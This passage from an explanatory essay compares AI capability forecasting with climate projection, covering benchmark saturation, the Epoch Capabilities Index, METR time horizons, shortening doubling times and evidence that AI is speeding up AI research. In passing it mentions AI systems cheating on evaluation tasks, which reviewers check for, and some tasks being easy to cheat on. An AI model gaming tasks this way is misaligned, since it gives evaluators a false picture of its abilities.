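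Forecasts that convert loss into a test score are roughly analogous to pattern scaling. A new mixture of training data, or reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics, can make these forecasts inaccurate by improving some abilities much more than others, just as aerosols change the pattern of warming by cooling some regions more than others.

But the multiples are far less stable in AI. Even the Arctic multiple stayed between three and four across very different scenarios, whereas GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition rose tenfold between its two largest versions.

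### Where the analogy fails

Regional temperatures must average out to the global temperature. The ocean covers about 70% of the Earth, so if the world warms by 2°C and the land by 3°C, the ocean must warm by (2 − 0.3 × 3) ÷ 0.7, or about 1.6°C. If a model gets the global figure right but predicts too much warming in one region, it must predict too little in another.

Pretraining loss is an average too, so the losses on different kinds of text must add up in the same way. But this barely constrains individual abilities. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a certain skill, and a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 5% to almost 100%. Its loss on each of them falls by about 3, but its average loss falls by only 0.00003. Marin's forecast with Delphi was off by 0.2%. For a loss of 2, that is an error of 0.004, more than 100 times the change due to the skill. The skill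 could therefore appear or not without noticeably affecting the forecast's accuracy. There is also no conservation law linking abilities, so a model that improves at chemistry need not get worse at law.

Known equations also help climate scientists find out why a regional projection failed. Physicists already knew how water and heat move, and they knew that older models left out the smaller movements, so Kang's group could look for the cause of the Pacific mismatch in eddies and clouds. AI researchers have less established theory to guide them. GPT-3's developers, for example, guessed wrong about why it failed the Word in Context test.

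In practice, this advantage has been slow to produce results. Richard Seager, a climate scientist quoted in the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific*, says the Pacific discrepancy has lasted 27 years and grown. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, Tiffany Shaw and Bjorn Stevens argue that scientists may have to rethink how models connect small-scale and large-scale processes if such failures persist and accumulate. Shaw and Stevens do not think the failures cast doubt on the physics of global warming.

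Climate scientists also know what they have to forecast. Räisänen and Ruokolainen could publish a range for each place in 2006 because they already knew which places to cover and a degree would mean the same thing in 2020. AI forecasters can give similar ranges for scores on existing tests, but not for an ability that nobody has yet thought to test.

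## Does AI capability have a measure as stable as temperature?

No measure of AI capability is yet as stable as the global temperature record. Benchmarks often stop separating the best systems within a few years, and researchers then switch to harder ones. Two projects try to provide a longer series. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons.

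METR's trend has been more reliable than its individual values. Similarly, scientists know how much Earth has warmed far more precisely than they know its actual temperature.

### How scientists build the temperature record

Thousands of weather stations measure air temperature on land, and ships and buoys measure sea surface temperature. Groups such as NASA and the UK's Met Office combine the readings into a global average.

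Researchers first correct temperature records for changes in how the measurements were taken. A station may move from a city roof to an airport, or get a new type of thermometer. To find these changes, researchers compare each station with its neighbours. If one station suddenly reads half a degree colder and those around it do not, the cause is probably the site or the instrument.

Sea temperature records need larger corrections. Sailors used to haul up water in buckets, and evaporation cooled it before they measured its temperature. Later ships measured water at the engine intake, which gave slightly warm readings. Buoys now supply most of the data and read about 0.1°C cooler than ships, so without a correction the switch to buoys would make the ocean appear to cool slightly. Overall, the corrections reduce the estimated warming since the 19th century, because they raise the early sea temperatures.

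The groups then convert each reading to an anomaly, which is its difference from the average at the same place over a baseline period. Suppose a valley station averages 12°C and a mountain station 4°C, so their mean is 8°C. If the mountain station closes and the region warms by 1°C, the mean temperature jumps by 5°C, to 13°C, while the mean anomaly rises by the correct 1°C.

Anomalies also make it easier to fill gaps. A mountain and a valley can differ by many degrees, but an unusually warm month tends to affect both. NASA's method uses stations up to 1,200 kilometres away to estimate the anomaly at a place without a station. Finally, the groups average the anomalies over a grid and weight each cell by its area, so Europe doesn't count for more than the Sahara just because it has more stations.

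For recent years, the annual temperature anomaly is uncertain by about 0.05°C, while the estimate of the planet's absolute temperature, about 14°C, could be wrong by around 0.5°C.

### Why six datasets may disagree about 2026

An uncertainty of a few hundredths of a degree matters when two years are nearly tied. If 2026 finishes close to 2024, some of the six datasets that Hausfather averages may show a record while others do not. The datasets use different sea temperature records and fill gaps in the Arctic differently. ERA5 is also a different kind of dataset, because it feeds observations into a weather model to reconstruct conditions everywhere.

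Figures for warming since pre-industrial times vary more, because few instruments existed in the late 19th century. A dataset with a slightly warmer starting point shows less total warming even if it matches the others for every recent decade.

The disagreements have little effect on long trends. From 1969 to 2000, the period of Sawyer's forecast, the records differ by only 0.05°C. A difference of that size can change which of two years ranks as hotter, but it is about 6% of the warming since 1970.

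### Why benchmarks do not form a single series

Like a thermometer with a short scale, a benchmark can measure only a limited range. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected the scores of 34 leading models released up to March 2026. The five best at coding were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of six or seven of the benchmark's 500 problems. Chance alone could move a score of 80% by nearly 2 points. The same five models differed by 9.1 points on the science test GPQA Diamond, so they still differed in capability in ways the coding test could no longer show.

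Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly. In Amin's data, models from before 2025 scored between 17% and 49%, and later ones scored between 42% and 81%. Amin cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues that found that about half of all benchmarks still in use were saturated.

Scores can also rise through contamination, which is when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 20. It will get those 20 right and 60% of the other 80, for a score of 68%. An outsider cannot tell this from a real improvement of 8 points. METR keeps many of its tasks private for this reason, and when it tests openly available models it uses only hosting companies that retain no data.

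Test conditions also change, and this affects scores. Better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench. When GPT-5.4 could use more computing while answering, its GPQA score rose by 7.8 points relative to what Amin's trend line predicts from its coding score. Companies report most of these scores themselves and can choose the settings.

The last difficulty is that benchmark designers choose tasks that the best current models sometimes get right, because a test that every model passes or every model fails provides no information about which model is better. It is as if meteorologists kept moving their stations to colder places as the world warmed. Before o3, the best scores were 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on the newer FrontierMath. These scores can't go on the same graph without some way to compare the difficulty of the tests.

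### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index provides such a comparison. Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The basic formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the published scores, from roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

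If two models have capabilities of 3 and 4 and a equals 1, the formula gives them scores of 95% and 98% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, which are hard to tell apart. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3, their scores are 50% and 73%. The scores of models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder the second one is, so the index can compare an old model tested only on the easy benchmark with a new one tested only on the hard benchmark.

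Climate scientists link an old station's record to its replacement's in much the same way, using a period when both were working. But both thermometers measure temperature, whereas a coding test and a science test measure partly different things. If designers add many new math and coding tests, a model that is especially good at those will rise in the index. This makes the faster growth since 2024 harder to interpret, because reasoning models and many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time.

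The units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that the model scored about 150. That change is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The spacing between models is a bigger problem, because it depends on assuming that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve of the same form. A different curve could fit the scores about equally well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but make some gaps larger and others smaller. The size of a 14-point gain in a year therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

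### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures AI capability in a unit that people already understand, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

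The AI system attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula as:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time, which can be measured in minutes. A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α ÷ β). When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39.

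Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. The two horizons are:

50% horizon = 2^(4.2 ÷ 0.6) = 2^7 = 128 minutes

80% horizon = 2^((4.2 − 1.39) ÷ 0.6) ≈ 26 minutes

The 80% horizon is not independent of the 50% horizon, because both are read from the same fitted curve. METR (2026) acknowledges that when a system gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the system has not become worse at anything.

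Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon means that METR's fitted curve gives a system a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people two hours. The system itself usually finishes much faster, and its success rate varies widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes in the first version of the test. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems they studied. All of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been an independent draw from the fitted curve. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR includes.

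### From the 2025 tasks to version 1.1

The first version, published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. The table shows how the 50% horizons of five systems changed.

| System | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
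|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Estimates for the older systems fell and those for the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Most of the new estimates still lay within the original confidence intervals, and the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to use the old measurements for systems from before 2023.

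Climate scientists also revise past temperatures, and they can apply a better correction to the whole record because the original readings survive. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems in its first version, partly because some older ones were no longer publicly available. In principle, though, AI researchers have the advantage, because they can run a new test on a stored model at any time, while nobody can take better measurements of the weather in 1900.

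In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a smaller revision, which corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. METR noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices because the best systems were solving most of the tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but did not take that figure literally. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and according to Cotra the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

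The interval is wide because METR needs failures as well as successes to find the point where a system succeeds half the time. If a system solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, so a few results can move that point a long way.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR could tell that the model was better than its predecessors but could not measure by how much.

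METR published version 2, which adds much longer tasks, on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

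The longer scale relies on weaker measurements, however. Most of the human times in version 2 are estimates, because it is expensive to pay several professionals to spend a week or more on the same task. Version 1.1 already had this problem, since METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

### How well the time horizon stands up to testing

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, fitted it to some groups of tasks, and predicted the results on the others. Both of their versions predicted better than a standard fit on all 12 measures, although some differences were small.

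The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2. A system therefore needs to improve much less to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same size on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have other flat or steep stretches for tasks longer than the ones they studied.

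They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's underlying ability (α in the formula) and rescaled it, the points nearly matched METR's published horizons. They suggest that METR's graph may be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post from late November, traced how errors in these times affect the results:

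- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons can move this much without changing the doubling time because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. Suppose METR measures horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours at intervals of four months. If the true values are all 2.3 times as high, they are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and they still double every four months. Temperature anomalies similarly cancel out an error of a fixed amount. A thermometer that always reads half a degree too warm still measures the amount of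 warming correctly.

A trend in temperature or AI capability is wrong if the measurement error changes over time, as it did when ships stopped using buckets to sample seawater. Suppose METR's measured time horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the estimates are accurate for short tasks but double the true value for the longest ones, the true horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours. That is three doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time is about 5.3 months.

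ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than the people who did the easier tasks would have needed, and progress has been faster than the graph shows. Climate scientists dealt with the equivalent problem by comparing temperature readings from ships and buoys in the same waters. METR could have the same people attempt tasks of every length, but this would be expensive for tasks that take weeks.

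Measuring a past trend well also does not determine how it will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves matched the past equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### Work that is hard to score

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe AI performance only on the kind of task in METR's collection. METR rates its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8. Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which that time had little connection with AI's success at understanding videos.

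Version 2 includes some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff assessed whether the tests would be useful in their own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has too few judgment tasks to calculate a trend for them yet.

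Companies' own records suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's graph were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

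That comparison probably overstates the gap. Naam derived the longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index rather than measuring them directly. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete as written. If a quarter of them were, no system could reach an 80% success rate. But this is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 30, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on the kind METR originally used.

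### The missing unit

Unlike temperature, general capability has no natural unit. Treating hours as one leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, AI would have gained more capability in those two and a half months than in its entire previous history.

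Most people would find that absurd. A logarithmic scale avoids the problem by counting the step as a little over one doubling, but it also turns the exponential growth into a straight line. Whether AI is improving steadily or ever faster therefore depends on the scale, and the data cannot determine which to use. The time people take may itself grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, part of the exponential curve reflects how humans work rather than how AI improves.

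Temperature measurement once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol do not expand in quite the same way, so early thermometers using different liquids gave different readings between their fixed points. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale based on the theory of heat that did not depend on any particular liquid. AI researchers have no comparable theory, and they calibrate their measures against people, whose performance varies greatly. On tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took several times as long as the engineers who maintained it.

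## Do the rules of AI progress stay fixed long enough to extrapolate?

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation the same way it did in 1967, when Manabe and Wetherald published their calculation. AI developers have changed their main method of improving systems several times since 2020, and each change made some forecasts wrong, usually too low. Broad measures of AI capability kept rising through these changes, but not at a constant rate. On METR's tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and it now doubles in less than four.

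AI has also begun to speed up AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Forecasters disagree about whether this will speed up progress further.

### From larger models to agents

In 2020 and 2021, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger. In 2022, Chinchilla showed that they should have trained them on much more text instead. Later that year, Minerva beat the 2021 contest's forecasts by combining extra training on mathematics with step-by-step answers.

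The next change came in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which developers trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and allowed to reason at length. Forecasts for FrontierMath made just before o3 were too low, and pretraining loss did not predict the improvement.

Some forecasters then expected too much from the new method. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump.

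The following year, a forecast erred in the opposite direction. By then developers were building agents, systems that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours. In March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. By November the best models could finish week-long tasks, although METR had changed its set of tasks by then.

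### How the doubling time shortened

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The table shows how the doubling time depends on the starting year and the set of tasks, using figures METR (2026) published with version 1.1.

| Models included | First version, 170 tasks | Version 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
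| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months), which is tenfold growth a year.

The latest drop in the doubling time, from four months to 3.6, is doubtful, although people often list it after the earlier drop from seven months to four. Changing the tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, about the same proportion as the drop from 131 days to 110. The 89-day figure is also shorter than the newest one. But new tasks cannot explain the whole speed-up, because the doubling time also falls within each column of the table.

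The conversion from human time to difficulty might explain some of it. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a steadily improving system would cross that range quickly. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and the models of the next two years crossed the range. But if this were the main cause, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days. Two estimates with wide error margins are weak evidence, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

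### Why did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. On three measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), progress had sped up. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

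This is evidence that new methods were the cause, but it is of limited help to forecasters. Nobody could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Epoch AI also could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because developers increased both within the same few months.

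The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such problems, but it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. The acceleration may therefore be real but limited to a narrower range of tasks than the indexes imply.

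Faster revenue growth is another possible cause, because more revenue pays for more compute. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of that article. But combined revenue can grow faster even if no company does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company earns $10 billion and triples each year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

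An index of the best AI systems can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving kind of model takes the lead, and it will slow down again if that kind of model nears its limits. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could multiply it by ten cheaply, but they can't do that once it takes a large share of the budget. For this reason, some forecasters expected the doubling time to rise back towards seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of that.

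### The reply from Moore's law

A trend can continue after the methods that produced it are replaced. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. Manufacturers have since changed the transistor's design, the materials in chips and the light used to print circuits, and the number of transistors on a chip has continued to grow exponentially. Companies had strong commercial reasons to have a new technology ready whenever the current one approached its limits, and AI companies have similar reasons.

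AI's short record gives this argument some support. METR's data run from GPT-2, a simple text predictor, to reasoning models that operate a computer. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

The rate in Moore's law did not stay fixed. In 1975 Moore changed his forecast from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years. Over a decade, that means 32 times as many components instead of 1,024 times. Some related trends also ended. Processors' clock speeds rose for decades and then almost levelled off in the mid-2000s, because smaller transistors no longer cut power use in proportion. An engineer in 1990 could reasonably have extrapolated either clock speeds or transistor counts, but only the forecast for transistor counts would have lasted.

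For AI, the Moore's law argument is a better reason to expect continued growth than to expect any particular doubling time. Over two years, the time horizon grows by a factor of 11 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of about 100 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Chip designers have long used computers to design better computers, but this kind of feedback is now much more direct in AI, because models write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results used to build their successors. Warming also has feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, but it does not create new mechanisms for trapping heat.

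The effect is hard to measure. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. They reported a threefold gain in speed, but METR expected that figure to overstate the gain in value. It also saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported value gains.

Output figures need just as much interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved. The calculation depends on the code being as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

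### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment. METR, which took no payment, assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

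METR compared the pace of AI progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

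METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

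*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The published case therefore depends heavily on an index of well-specified tasks. That index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" is less precise than it would be for warming, which is measured in degrees per decade.

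In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so the two growth rates add. If each had supplied half of past growth, and training compute grew no faster than before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

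Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally:

rate of finding new methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

Finding methods two to three times as quickly with the same compute then takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

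The agreement between ten and twelve is weak support, since one rests on a chain of assumptions and the other is a self-report. METR's survey respondents estimated their gain in value at about twofold as of March. Anthropic's researchers may benefit far more than other people, or the tools may have improved greatly by October. AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### Will the acceleration compound?

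The outcome depends on how strong each round of feedback is. In the climate, each degree of warming causes about 0.6°C more through feedbacks, which causes another 0.35°C, and so on. The additions shrink, so the warming levels off.

For AI, the corresponding question is whether each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If the first takes ten months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of doublings would take less than 50 months in total (10 ÷ 0.2), unless progress hits a physical limit. If each doubling takes longer than the last, progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

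Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links:

- Better models supply more research labour. This link looks much stronger to Davidson than it did before METR's assessment.
- More labour produces more research progress. A doubled pace without faster growth in compute counts against economists who expected experiments to become a bottleneck at once, but the bottleneck could still appear later.
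- More research effort produces better models. Davidson revised this link upwards only a little.

Davidson concludes that the acceleration may or may not compound, but that full automation of AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't.

The AI Futures Project, which had earlier pushed back the dates of its *AI 2027* scenario, is more confident. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that in 2027 an AI researcher will be good enough that a company would rather rely on it than on the best human team. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%.

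Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, and the median date for such a researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Climate scientists filter their models in a similar way, but they use several kinds of evidence. When an event happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the runs that match it may still share the fault that made the model wrong. The group acknowledges that it has not established why the model failed.

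Ramez Naam thinks the people making such forecasts mistake benchmark results for real work. He says the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's own internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, and he criticises Anthropic for withholding comparable data. AI with a short horizon on real tasks could still speed up research a lot, because researchers can give it many short pieces of work. But a short horizon makes it less likely that AI will soon run whole research projects unaided.

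### Climate is not entirely stationary

The rate of warming has also roughly doubled since 2012, but the competing explanations all use the same physics. The strength of the feedbacks can change, though. In its 2021 report, the IPCC expects them to amplify warming more as the pattern of ocean temperatures shifts, so a sensitivity estimated from past warming may be too low for the future. Warming also thaws permafrost, which releases more carbon. The report's central estimate is 18 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100 for each degree of warming, less than two years of current human emissions, but the range runs from 3 to 41 billion.

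Thresholds are harder to predict. An ice sheet can shrink so far that it goes on melting after temperatures stop rising, partly because its surface sinks into warmer air. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, could collapse and cool much of Europe while the rest of the world warmed. The IPCC had only medium confidence that this would not happen before 2100. The thermometer record contains no such collapse, so a model can reproduce the whole record and still get the threshold wrong.

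## Can AI forecasts separate scenarios from model error, as climate projections do?

Climate scientists can estimate how much of a projection's uncertainty comes from future emissions and how much from their models. AI forecasters can make a similar split only roughly. Money, chips and regulation are fairly clear inputs to AI progress. Better training methods are also an input, but they are harder to separate from the outcome, because AI now helps produce them and researchers tend to estimate their value from the same capability gains a forecast is supposed to predict.

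### Emissions scenarios

Climate projections depend on emissions scenarios, which are assumed emissions paths. Modelling groups run the same few scenarios, so differences between their results can't come from different guesses about coal use.

The models behind the IPCC's 2007 report used scenarios such as A2 (high emissions), A1B (medium) and B1 (low). Some later scenarios are named after the radiative forcing they reach by about 2100, such as RCP8.5 (8.5 watts per square metre) and RCP2.6 (2.6 watts per square metre).

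Climate scientists attach no probabilities to these scenarios. In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) add that the lack of probabilities does not make the scenarios equally likely. The average of a high and a low scenario is therefore not a best guess about the future.

### Splitting the uncertainty into three parts

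Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, took 15 climate models that had each run the three scenarios above, which gave them 45 simulations. They calculated three variances (a variance is the square of a typical deviation):

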